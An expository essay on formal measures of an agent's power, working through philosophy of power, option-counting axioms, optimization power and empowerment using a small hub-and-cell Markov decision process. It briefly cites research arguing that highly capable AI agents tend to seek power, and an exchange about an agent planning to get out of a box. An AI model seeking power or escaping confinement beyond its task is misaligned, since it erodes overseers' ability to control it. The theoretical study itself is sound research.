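# Formal measures of an agent's power and how well they fit the ordinary idea of power

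## What a measure of power is supposed to measure

Power, in its broadest ordinary sense, is the ability to bring things about. People ascribe it to presidents, parents, firms and armies, and they compare amounts of it easily. A free person, for example, has more than a prisoner, and someone with money usually has more than someone without. A formal measure of power takes a mathematical description of an agent and its situation and returns a number, which should be higher when the agent has more power. In the 1950s, the political scientist Robert Dahl hoped to make power a measurable quantity. More recently, computer scientists have proposed their own measures. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes one in order to make precise the claim that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals.

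The question for all these proposals is what number, if any, shows that one agent in one situation has more power than another. There may be no such number. Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable causal capacity, one that works in much the same way across very different social conditions. He examines the ability to use force, access to resources, and collective acceptance, and finds that none of them qualifies. If he is right, there is no single ingredient of power to measure. A measure could still relate an agent to a full description of its surroundings, as most formal measures do.

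### Power-to and power-over

*Power-to* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not it uses that ability. *Power-over* is an agent's ability to affect what other agents do or get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Thomas Hobbes as a classic source for power-to, and Max Weber and Dahl for power-over. Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means of obtaining some apparent future good. Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

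Weber's and Dahl's definitions need at least two people. A castaway who finds a boat can do a great deal that he could not do before, but neither definition captures this change. Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, raises a related difficulty from social psychology, where researchers mostly study power as control over someone else's outcomes. In one experiment, for example, one of two participants decides how to split ten dollars between them. Pratto challenges purely relational definitions by asking how her own power compares with Montezuma's, a question that makes sense even though the two never had a relationship. She instead defines empowerment as the state of being able to achieve one's goals, and traces power to the party's capacity and what its environment makes possible.

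Another argument is that power-over is a kind of power-to. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, points to the word "can" in Dahl's definition. If A can get B to do something, then A has the power to get B to do it, so power over B is a power-to whose outcome is B's conduct. A power over someone that was not a power to do, obtain or prevent anything would not be power. Parietti credits the argument to Peter Morriss and, before him, Hanna Pitkin, and thinks it should have settled the matter. The matter is still not fully settled, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pitkin herself among those who hold that power-to and power-over are different concepts that no single account should try to combine.

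In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) thinks that defenders of the opposite view, that all social power is power over others, confuse power-over with power-despite-resistance, the ability to get one's way even when others oppose it. Weber's definition contains both. But the two are different. A teacher has power over pupils who are happy to do as she asks, and a climber can get up a mountain against the wishes of people he has no power over.

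Steven Lukes, who wrote one of the standard books on power, objected in its 1974 edition that talk of power-to hides conflict, which is what people care about when they study power. By 2005 he had come to treat power-over as one kind of ability. His original worry still applies to measurement, because a measure that lumps all outcomes together could give a hermit with a vast library the same score as a petty tyrant. If power-over is a kind of power-to, the remedy is to look separately at the outcomes that consist in what other agents do or get. Keith Dowding's vocabulary, as *Power and Luck* (2012) sets it out, already allows for this. "Outcome power" is the ability to bring about outcomes, and "social power" is the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives.

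### Having power and exercising it

On the dispositional view, power is a capacity, and an agent may have a great deal of it without ever using any. A disposition is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, and it holds whether or not those conditions ever arise. Faridun Sattarov's example, cited in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Power and Technology*, is that someone who can read still has that ability while asleep. Lukes, in his later work, calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality".

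Morriss and others call the mistake of identifying power with its use the exercise fallacy. The charge grew out of an early dispute over Dahl's work, which Parietti recounts. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz complained that Dahl could detect power only where someone visibly exercised it, whereas a dominant group may keep an issue off the agenda without doing anything an observer could record.

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what it might want, and he uses different tests for having power and using it. A person has the power to get an outcome if it would come about were they to favour it. Whether they used power to get an outcome depends on whether they actually favoured it. Suppose a man pulls out his wallet to give alms and is promptly robbed. He helped cause the robbery and had the power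 to get himself robbed, but he did not exercise that power because he did not want to be robbed. An undercover officer who flashed a wallet in the same street, hoping to be robbed, would be exercising it. Abizadeh's example of someone with power he does not want is John Stuart Mill, who deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife and perhaps never used it, but still had it.

The counterfactual matters because an actor may get what it wants by luck. Dowding defines an actor's power as the probability that it gets what it wants if it acts, taken across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. If others happen to want the same thing, the actor is lucky but no more powerful. Abizadeh and Dowding disagree about people who get their way without acting, such as a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before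 he speaks. Dowding calls passively benefiting from social structures "systematic luck". Abizadeh replies that other mafiosi, who have to plead and bribe for the same service, envy the godfather for his power. Ordinary usage seems to support Abizadeh, but his kind of power is awkward to model, for a reason explained after the model is introduced.

Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional view, citing Sattarov. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, money helps with many goals, and being physically restrained hinders most of them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sattarov himself is a pluralist who distinguishes particular episodes of power-over, dispositional power-to, the systemic power of networks and institutions, and a constitutive power that shapes the actors themselves. The review says he thinks it dogmatic to declare any one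 analysis correct. When he discusses people's dispositional power, he has morally or socially significant outcomes in mind. Turner and colleagues drop that restriction, and in their model any assignment of numbers to situations can serve as a goal.

Parietti objects that the dispositional view is circular as a definition, because it explains power as the ability to do things, and ability cannot be explained without referring to power. He prefers to call power a modal concept, one that distinguishes what is possible from what is necessary. A formal model does not remove this circularity, because whoever builds it must first specify what the agent can do in each situation and what would follow. A measure of power is therefore only as good as the model it is calculated from.

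### The hub and the cell

A very small *Markov decision process* (MDP) is enough to compare measures of power. Its only states are a hub, three rooms and a cell. The hub has three doors, each leading to a different room. An agent in the hub must go through one of them at the next step, and it then stays in that room permanently. An agent that starts in the cell can never leave it.

A *state* is one complete situation. The states here are the hub, the three rooms and the cell, written $\mathcal{S} = \{h, r_1, r_2, r_3, c\}$.

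An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$. In the hub, trying the first door always leads to $r_1$, so $T(r_1 \mid h, a_1) = 1$. Turner and colleagues give the agent the same actions in every state, so an agent in the cell can also try $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$, but it stays in the cell whichever it tries. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

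A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, $\pi : \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. For example, $\pi(h) = a_2$ means that the agent takes the second door when it is at the hub.

A *reward function* gives each state a number, $R : \mathcal{S} \to \mathbb{R}$, and represents one possible goal. An agent that cares only about being in the first room has $R(r_1) = 1$ and a reward of 0 everywhere else.

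The *discount rate* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

The *optimal value* of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can be expected to collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s, \gamma) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

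For the agent that wants the first room, the best policy from the hub is to take the first door. The agent gets no reward at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the optimal value is $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal value from the cell is 0. If the agent instead wants to be in the cell, with $R(c) = 1$ and 0 elsewhere, the cell has an optimal value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ and the hub has 0.

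A contented prisoner is lucky but not powerful because, in Abizadeh's counterfactual, if he had wanted anything else, he would not have got it. The agent at the hub could have had whichever of the three rooms it wanted. Optimal value under a single goal therefore measures how well off an agent is relative to that goal, but a measure of power must also account for goals the agent does not have. Turner and colleagues do this by averaging over many reward functions, in a measure they call POWER.

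The example also illustrates the exercise fallacy. An observer who watches the agent go from the hub into the first room sees the same thing he would see if the hub had only one door, even though the other two doors give the agent more power. By entering the first room, the agent uses its power to choose among the three rooms and loses it, and it can then do no more than a prisoner can.

An agent one step short of the hub is a harder case. After a talk in June 2020, Rob Miles asked Alexander Turner the general question of whether an agent in a box with a good plan for getting out already has the power it would have outside. In an MDP, the answer depends largely on the discount rate. From a corridor that leads only to the hub, the goal of being in the first room has an optimal value of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, or 8.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, slightly less than the 9 at the hub. With $\gamma$ close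 to 1, the proportional difference nearly disappears, so power the agent can gain later counts almost as much as power it has now.

Two features of the model affect every measure that uses optimal value. The first is that an agent's wants affect the world only through its actions, since the transition probabilities do not depend on the reward function. These measures therefore leave out the power Abizadeh's godfather has through henchmen who guess his wishes, unless the modeller writes those wishes into the state. The second is that "any policy" includes policies the agent would never think of. In the same talk, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. He suggested that some bizarre sequence of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it. If so, the victim's average optimal value is still high, although everyone would call him nearly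 powerless. Turner proposed measuring instead how well a particular learning algorithm, say one of human ability, would do at many goals in that position. Ben Pace asked how one would determine which policies such an algorithm could find, and Turner said he had no clean answer yet. The difference between the best policy and the policies an agent could find does not show up in the hub, because the agent only has to pick a door.

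Everyone would agree that the hub gives the agent more power than the cell, but how much more is less obvious. Having three rooms available instead of one might triple the agent's power, or the advantage might be smaller if two of the rooms were nearly alike or if no plausible goal made the third worth entering. The measures give different values for this advantage because of how each one is constructed.

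It is also unclear whether any such figure describes the physical world. The hub is a single state only because someone drew it that way. A real room with a person in it has an enormous number of microscopic arrangements. Its doors can stick, and moving takes energy. A measure stated in physical terms would need a principled way to group those arrangements into a short list of states and to identify which part of the whole is the agent.

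If a well-built measure ranked the cell above the hub, most people would take that as a refutation of the measure. Turner and colleagues reason this way when they recommend POWER because it matches intuition in cases where a rival measure, empowerment, does not. Theorists disagree about whether a theory of power must fit ordinary judgments like these. Parietti wants a definition that keeps as much of the word's common meaning as possible, and blames the confusion in the literature partly on scholars who build concepts to suit some further purpose. Mark Haugaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would judge a conception of power by how well it serves the theorist's task.

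## Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

The simplest way to measure an agent's power is to count the states it can reach. An agent in the hub can be in any of three rooms after one step, so it scores 3. An agent in the cell can only stay there, so it scores 1. An agent that has gone through one of the doors also scores 1, as it should.

An agent's *reachable set* is the set of states it can be in after a stated time. The number of states can depend on the time chosen. An agent in the corridor that leads only to the hub scores 1 if one looks one step ahead and 3 if one looks two steps ahead, and the definition does not specify which to use. It may also seem odd that a prisoner scores 1 rather than 0. Taking the logarithm of the count fixes this, since $\log_2 1 = 0$, and turns a score of 3 into $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. In a deterministic world this logarithm is the agent's empowerment,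 a measure from information theory.

### What might happen and what the agent can bring about

Suppose someone rewires the hub so that every door leads to each of the three rooms with probability 1/3. The agent can still end up in any of the three rooms, but its choice of door doesn't affect which one. It has no more power than the agent in the cell, yet a count of possible states gives it a score of 3.

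*Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys ways of ranking both sets of outcomes that might befall someone under complete uncertainty and sets of options that someone may choose from. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) uses two cases to show how much the value of a set depends on who chooses from it. If nature draws an outcome at random, adding a poor outcome lowers what the person can expect. If a mortal enemy chooses, the person gets the worst outcome in the set, so adding outcomes can make the result worse but never better.

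Counting only the states that the agent can guarantee would give the agent in the rewired hub a score of 0, below the prisoner's 1, although the two are equally powerless. It would also lower the original hub's score from 3 to 0 if the doors led to a wrong room one time in a hundred, although the agent there would have lost almost no power.

The philosopher Nicolas Côté objects to all-or-nothing counting on similar grounds. According to *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), he complains that existing measures treat options as either perfectly accessible or perfectly inaccessible, and he wants degrees in between. In his example, Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina have the same four options every night for a week, including working on job applications and going out to drink with friends. Counting their options gives them equal freedom, although Willy may be unable to work on applications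 every night of the week.

Foster considers a count with degrees, in which each option belongs to the set to some extent between 0 and 1 and the measure adds up the extents. One way to apply this to the hub is to give each state the highest probability with which the agent can reach it:

$$\sum_{s'} \max_{a} T(s' \mid s, a).$$

The ordinary hub still scores 3, and the hub with slightly unreliable doors scores 2.97. The rewired hub scores $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = 1$, the same as the cell. In general, this sum equals 1 exactly when the agent's choice of action doesn't affect what happens next. So counting can work under uncertainty, at least when the probabilities are known.

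### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Most of the careful work on counting options comes from welfare economics, where the aim is to measure freedom of choice. The economist Frank Knight thought part of this freedom was better called "power". In his view, a citizen who cannot afford something lacks the power to buy it, and it is a misuse of words to say he lacks the freedom. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, quotes Knight and replies that the label may not matter, so long as people give due importance to what a person can actually do or be. Freedom in this positive sense is close to power-to, so a theorem about one is relevant to the other.

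Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible-looking axioms leave counting as the only way to rank sets of options. Call a set of options a menu. Write $A \succsim B$ when menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as menu $B$, $A \succ B$ when it offers more, and $A \sim B$ when the two offer the same amount. The ranking must be transitive, so that $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$ together imply $A \succsim C$. The axioms are:

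1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, leaves their ranking unchanged. If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ if and only if $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$.

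The three rooms show why these axioms imply that menus are ranked by counting their options. The first axiom gives $\{r_1\} \sim \{r_2\}$. By independence, adding $r_3$ to both sides gives $\{r_1, r_3\} \sim \{r_2, r_3\}$. In general, swapping an option in a menu for one outside it doesn't change the amount of freedom. Repeated swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. The second axiom gives $\{r_1, r_2\} \succ \{r_1\}$, and adding $r_3$ to both sides gives $\{r_1, r_2, r_3\} \succ \{r_1, r_3\}$. Adding an option to any menu raises its ranking in the same way, so a menu with more options always ranks above one with fewer.

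The axioms imply that any two menus can be compared, so this doesn't have to be a separate assumption. But the theorem determines only how menus rank. The logarithm or square of the count would rank them identically, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that three rooms provide three times as much power as one.

Foster weakens the axioms in turn to test how much the result depends on each. If adding an option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, one new ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If independence covers only adding options and not removing them, the possible rankings also include counts that stop at some ceiling, so a fourth option, for example, might add nothing to a menu of three. Some form of counting remains after both changes. Foster concludes that the result depends on the first axiom, which he calls simple anonymity, and he thinks this is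 the axiom its supporters have to justify. He asks why a measure should ignore people's preferences, if they are known, when it compares two menus of one option each.

### Bad options and near-duplicates

Amartya Sen objected to counting options because many bad options, or many nearly identical ones, add little to a person's freedom. Suppose the second and third rooms are on fire. The hub still scores 3, but an agent that wants to stay alive can use only one room.

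The first axiom is easier to defend than Foster allows if the aim is to measure power rather than how good someone's opportunities are. A prisoner in a pleasant cell is better off than a prisoner in a burning one, but neither can change where he is, so it seems right to give them equal power. The problem is that independence extends this judgment to larger menus. If a pleasant room alone gives as much power as a burning room alone, then adding a second pleasant room to each menu must leave them equal, so a choice between two pleasant rooms counts for no more than a choice between a pleasant room and a burning one.

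Near-duplicates also conflict with independence. Suppose the first two rooms are almost exactly alike and the third is quite different. The first room alone and the third alone are tied, since neither offers any choice. Adding the second room to each should break the tie, because the second and third together offer a real choice and the first and second hardly do. But Foster keeps the half of independence which says that adding the same options to two menus should not upset their ranking, and he regards it as fundamental to freedom. Anyone who accepts this judgment about near-duplicates has to give up that half or deny that all single-option menus are equal.

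Most replies to Sen's objection still add up options but change how much each one contributes. Foster suggests a weighted count, in which every option has a positive weight and a menu's score is the sum of the weights. With weights of 1 for the pleasant room and 0.1 for each burning one, the hub scores 1.2. This handles bad options reasonably well but cannot handle near-duplicates, because each option's weight is fixed, while a near-duplicate is redundant only when the option it resembles is also on the menu.

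A different reply is to measure variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares menus by the range their options cover, and looks for ways to settle conflicts between range and number. For example, if the rooms differed only in temperature, at 18, 19 and 30 degrees, the first two would span one degree and the last two eleven. A fourth room at 25 degrees would increase the number of options but not the range. To use any measure of this kind, someone has to decide which differences between options count and how much each matters. Someone who cares about noise and not temperature would rank the same rooms differently.

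Economists who are willing to use the agent's preferences can apply a simpler rule and value a menu by its best option. Foster illustrates the rule's limitation with Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. The rule gives her menu the same value whether civil engineering is her only option or one of many careers open to her. Sen thinks that unchosen options can matter even to someone who would never take them. Fasting and starving both involve going without food, but a person is fasting only if they could have eaten. On this view, entering the first room from the hub differs from entering it from a corridor with one door.

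A measure of a menu can reasonably include both the quality and the quantity of its options, but the ranking of menus can depend on how the two are combined. Suppose an agent prefers the first of three rooms to the second and the second to the third. We can measure a menu's quality by the number of rooms, on or off the menu, that its best room beats or ties, including itself. A menu with only the first room has quality 3 and quantity 1, while a menu with the second and third has quality 2 and quantity 2. A rule that puts quality first ranks the single room higher, a rule that puts quantity first ranks the pair higher, and a simple average of the two numbers ranks them equally.

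Averaging also has the defect that adding the same option to two menus can reverse their ranking, which Foster shows in a longer example. A menu with quality 7 and quantity 3 has an average of 5, so it ranks above a menu with quality 5 and quantity 4, whose average is 4.5. If both menus gain an option of quality 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the second menu ranks higher.

*Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* identifies a more general difficulty with Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement a ranking by freedom. The combined ranking is transitive only if the agent's preferences agree with the freedom ranking wherever that ranking compares two situations. It can therefore be intransitive if the agent sometimes prefers the less free situation. Even then, the combined ranking can satisfy a weaker form of consistency, in which A ranks strictly above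 C whenever A ranks strictly above B and B strictly above C, but ties need not carry over in the same way.

A defender of counting can say that these problems come from expecting a neutral measure to include value judgments. Once a measure discounts bad options, somebody has to decide which options are bad. Sen accepts this and calls the problem of weighing different capabilities "inescapably evaluational". Results about uncertain preferences give some reason to agree with him. Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning a probability to each preference the agent might turn out to have and averaging the value of the best option across them. Foster notes that this can reduce to the plain count when every possible ordering of the options is equally likely. Counting therefore suits cases where we have no idea what the agent might want, but we usually have some idea what people want.

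### One room or two

All of this takes the list of options as given, but the list depends on how the modeller describes the building. Suppose the first room contains a lamp that the agent can leave on or switch off on entering. A modeller who ignores the lamp counts three states that the agent can reach from the hub. Treating "lamp on" and "lamp off" as separate states raises the count to four, even though the building and what the agent cares about are the same.

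The problem would be milder for the sum of best probabilities if the agent could not control the lamp. If a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on, the count of possible states still rises to 4, and the count of guaranteed states falls to 2, because the agent can no longer guarantee either version of the first room. But the sum of best probabilities stays at $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1 + 1 = 3$. Adding details that the agent cannot affect does not change this sum, which rises only when the new description includes something the agent can control.

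A count of reachable states includes trivial differences that an agent controls. If the cell has ten lamps, each with its own switch, and every pattern of lamps counts as a separate state, the prisoner can reach $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, while the agent in the hub can still reach only 3. Taking logarithms narrows the gap to 10 bits against 1.58, but the prisoner still scores higher. Almost everyone would still say that the agent in the hub has more power.

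Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from a fixed list of distinct options and treats every distinction on the list as equally important. If the lamp's two settings are separate options, the axioms require that having both is better than having one; otherwise the axioms don't apply to them.

The modeller could merge any states between which the agent is indifferent. That removes the lamp from the count but makes the measure depend on what the agent wants. An agent that wants only to be indoors would be indifferent among all three rooms, so its score at the hub would fall to 1. Merging only states that no plausible agent would distinguish avoids this, but the modeller must then say which agents are plausible.

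Another approach is to give each state a weight and divide the weight when the state is divided. If the first room has a weight of 1, its lamp-on and lamp-off versions can have a half each, and the hub scores 3 under either description. Mathematically, this puts a *measure* on the space of outcomes, which is a rule that gives each region a size so that the sizes of separate parts add up to the size of the whole. The score no longer depends on how finely the rooms are described, but it does depend on the measure, and someone has to justify giving each room the same size. Physics might provide a justification, but it would have to cover the weights as well as the list of states.

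### Optimization power

A measure on outcomes is also one of the two ingredients of *optimization power*, a quantity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced as a foundation for his account of intelligence. The other ingredient is the agent's preference ordering. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the outcome that actually came about and asks what share of all possible outcomes the agent would have ranked at least as high. The smaller the share, the more the agent has achieved. If $\mu$ is the measure, $\Omega$ the set of all possible outcomes and $x$ the outcome achieved, then

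$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\mu(\{y \in \Omega : y \text{ ranks at least as high as } x\})}{\mu(\Omega)}.$$

When there are finitely many equally weighted outcomes, this is again a matter of counting. Suppose the prisoner with ten lamps has a strict order of preference among the 1,024 patterns. If he sets the lamps to his favourite, only 1 outcome in 1,024 ranks at least as high, so his optimization power is $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$ bits. His second favourite would give 9 bits. If he leaves the switches alone and the pattern is random, the score is 1 bit or less about half the time.

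He has the same control over the lamps in all of these cases, so the score depends on how he used his power rather than how much he had. Using optimization power as a measure of power would therefore commit the exercise fallacy. Yudkowsky does not propose this, but one of the first commenters on his post asked how the quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in any one domain, and in the post he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

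The score also depends on a single ranking of the outcomes. If the three rooms and the cell are four equally weighted outcomes, an agent that starts in the hub, wants the first room most and enters it scores 2 bits. It would score 0 for entering the same room if it ranked that room last. A prisoner who likes the cell best also scores 2 bits, just for staying there.

An observer who chooses the preference ordering after seeing the outcome can give any outcome a high score. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking sequence. If the ordering ranks that exact sequence first, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization. He proposes attributing a preference to a mind only when doing so shortens the total description of what one observes, including the length of the statement of the preference. This gives an observer a reason to dismiss the coin's supposed preference,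 but not necessarily the contented prisoner's, since he may really prefer his cell.

Under a better baseline, the prisoner scores 0. Yudkowsky intended to compare the outcome with what would have happened without optimization, and an unoptimized prisoner would certainly have stayed in the cell too. For the agent in the hub, a natural baseline is to pick a door at random, which gives 1.58 bits for reaching the favourite of the three rooms. When the baseline is uniform over the reachable states, as it is here, the most optimization power an agent with strict preferences can show is the logarithm of the number of those states. The count therefore determines the agent's maximum score, and its actual score measures how close it came to that maximum.

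The number of bits is still a poor guide to how much is at stake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two positions are equally likely to begin with, setting the switch correctly takes 1 bit of optimization, a tenth of what the prisoner achieves by arranging his lamps.

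## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can shape its future

*Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much an agent could affect what happens next, whatever it actually does. Optimization power is also measured in bits, but it measures how well the agent has done. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in their 2005 paper *Empowerment* as the common factor in several things that living creatures seem to pursue. A bacterium with more sugar around it survives longer and can move to more places, a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, and a person with more money has more options. Counting the available actions is a poor way to compare such situations, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues handle both problems by treating the agent's actions as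 a signal sent through the world and measuring how much of that signal could arrive.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

The *entropy* of an uncertain outcome is the average surprise at learning it, where an outcome of probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a random choice among three equally likely rooms has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

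The *mutual information* between an action $A$ and the next state $S'$ is the average amount by which learning the action reduces the entropy of the state:

$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A) = \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, \log_2 \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{p(s')}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $p(s')$ is the resulting overall probability of state $s'$. The first term, $H(S')$, is high when many different states may occur. The second, $H(S' \mid A)$, is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. Mutual information is therefore high when the outcomes vary a lot and the agent's action accounts for the variation.

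Suppose the agent in the hub picks each door with probability 1/3. Someone who doesn't know which door it took has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the room. Learning the door removes all of it, so the mutual information between door and room is 1.58 bits. If the agent always takes the first door, the room is already certain and the mutual information is 0. The mutual information therefore depends on how the agent chooses doors, even when the hub stays the same.

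*Channel capacity* removes the dependence on habits. It is the highest mutual information that any choice of the probabilities $p(a)$ can produce, and so it depends only on how outcomes respond to actions. Claude Shannon introduced it to measure how much a communication line can carry. Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's *$n$-step empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from its next $n$ actions to what it observes at the end of them. If the agent observes the whole state, this is

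$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_0, \dots, a_{n-1})} I(A_0, \dots, A_{n-1};\, S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

The hub has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and the cell has 0 because every action there has the same result. The rewired hub, where every door leads to a random room, also has 0. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. An agent that always takes the first door has as much empowerment at the hub as one that varies its choice, so the measure avoids the exercise fallacy.

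The maximization also separates influence from correlation. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever it is about to rain creates mutual information between the umbrella and the rain, but has no power over the weather. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will", whose actions don't depend on the state of the world. If the person took the umbrella at random, their choice would carry no information about the rain.

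### Unreliable doors

Now suppose each door in the hub leads to the intended room with probability 0.9 and to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The doors are alike, so the best the agent can do is pick each with probability 1/3, which again makes the three rooms equally likely. But someone who knows which door the agent took is still a little unsure of the room:

$$H(S' \mid A) = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 2\,(0.05 \log_2 0.05) \approx 0.569.$$

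Empowerment falls to $1.585 - 0.569 \approx 1.02$ bits.

This is a steep fall, given that the doors still work 90% of the time. The agent's empowerment is now barely above the 1 bit it would have in a hub with two perfectly reliable doors and no way into the third room. Yet if the agent is equally likely to want any of the three rooms, it reaches the one it wants 90% of the time with the unreliable doors and only two-thirds of the time with the two reliable ones. Most people would say that the unreliable doors give it clearly more power.

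The discrepancy arises because capacity describes what a channel can do over many uses, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out. Someone who sends a long message through a noisy line can make errors as rare as they like by using part of the signal to correct them, and capacity is the maximum rate at which the message itself can then get through. That rate would matter to an agent that walked through the hub thousands of times to send a message, but an agent that passes through once cares how likely it is to end up where it wanted.

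Capacity does better at measuring the power to prevent things. Suppose each door leads at random to one of the two rooms that don't share its number. The agent can't guarantee that it reaches any particular room, but it can avoid any one room it chooses. Knowing which door the agent took leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, so empowerment is $1.58 - 1 = 0.58$ bits. A count of the rooms the agent can guarantee reaching would be zero.

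### Computing the capacity

When the actions are not alike, the best probabilities are usually not obvious. The standard way to find them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step:

1. Start with any probabilities $p(a)$ that give every action some chance.
2. For each outcome, use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each action is to have produced it: $q(a \mid s') = p(a)\,T(s' \mid s, a) \,/\, \sum_{b} p(b)\,T(s' \mid s, b)$.
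3. Give each action a new probability proportional to $\prod_{s'} q(a \mid s')^{T(s' \mid s, a)}$. This favours actions whose outcomes make it easy to tell that the agent took them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information stops rising.

Suppose a building has two rooms and three doors. The first two doors each lead reliably to their own room, and the third leads to either room with equal probability. The calculation starts by giving each door a probability of 1/3. If the agent ends up in the first room, the chance that it used the first door is 2/3 and the chance that it used the third is 1/3. By symmetry, step 3 gives the doors weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which become probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Further rounds cut the third door's probability to 1/9, then 1/17, and so on towards zero. The mutual information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, approaching 1 bit.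 The third door adds nothing to the agent's empowerment because the agent can already reach either room reliably through the other two.

These probabilities are used to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. An agent that knows which room it wants, for example, has no reason to choose doors at random.

For longer horizons, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action. Three possible actions at each of ten steps give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that this exponential growth soon makes exact calculation infeasible, so researchers sample the sequences or, where actions and states are continuous, approximate the channel with a simpler one.

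### The choice of horizon and sensor

Like a count of reachable states, empowerment depends on the horizon, or how far ahead one looks. A short horizon leaves out power that the agent is about to gain, as in the corridor one step short of the hub. A very long one can erase differences between states. In a deterministic world where the agent can wait and can get from any state to any other, every state has the same empowerment once the horizon is long enough to reach everything. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. But researchers who use empowerment to guide behaviour have reasons to like short horizons. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) list as an advantage that an agent can compute the measure from the local dynamics alone.

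Two outcomes count as different only if the agent's sensor distinguishes them. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor registers only which page is open at the end, but different results if it also registers the feeling of the hand moving. To avoid judging this from outside, they define what an agent does entirely by what it perceives. In another of their examples, a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

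Counting only the effects an agent can sense fits an account of how a creature might sense its own options better than it fits the ordinary idea of power. Someone who leaves a fortune in a will has the power to decide who gets it, although he will never perceive the result. An agent in the hub whose sensor can't tell the rooms apart has an empowerment of 0, but it could still reach any room it chose if it had been told which door led where. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate of it, and they treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. That equivalence seems acceptable for the cell only because the model leaves out everything a live prisoner could do there.

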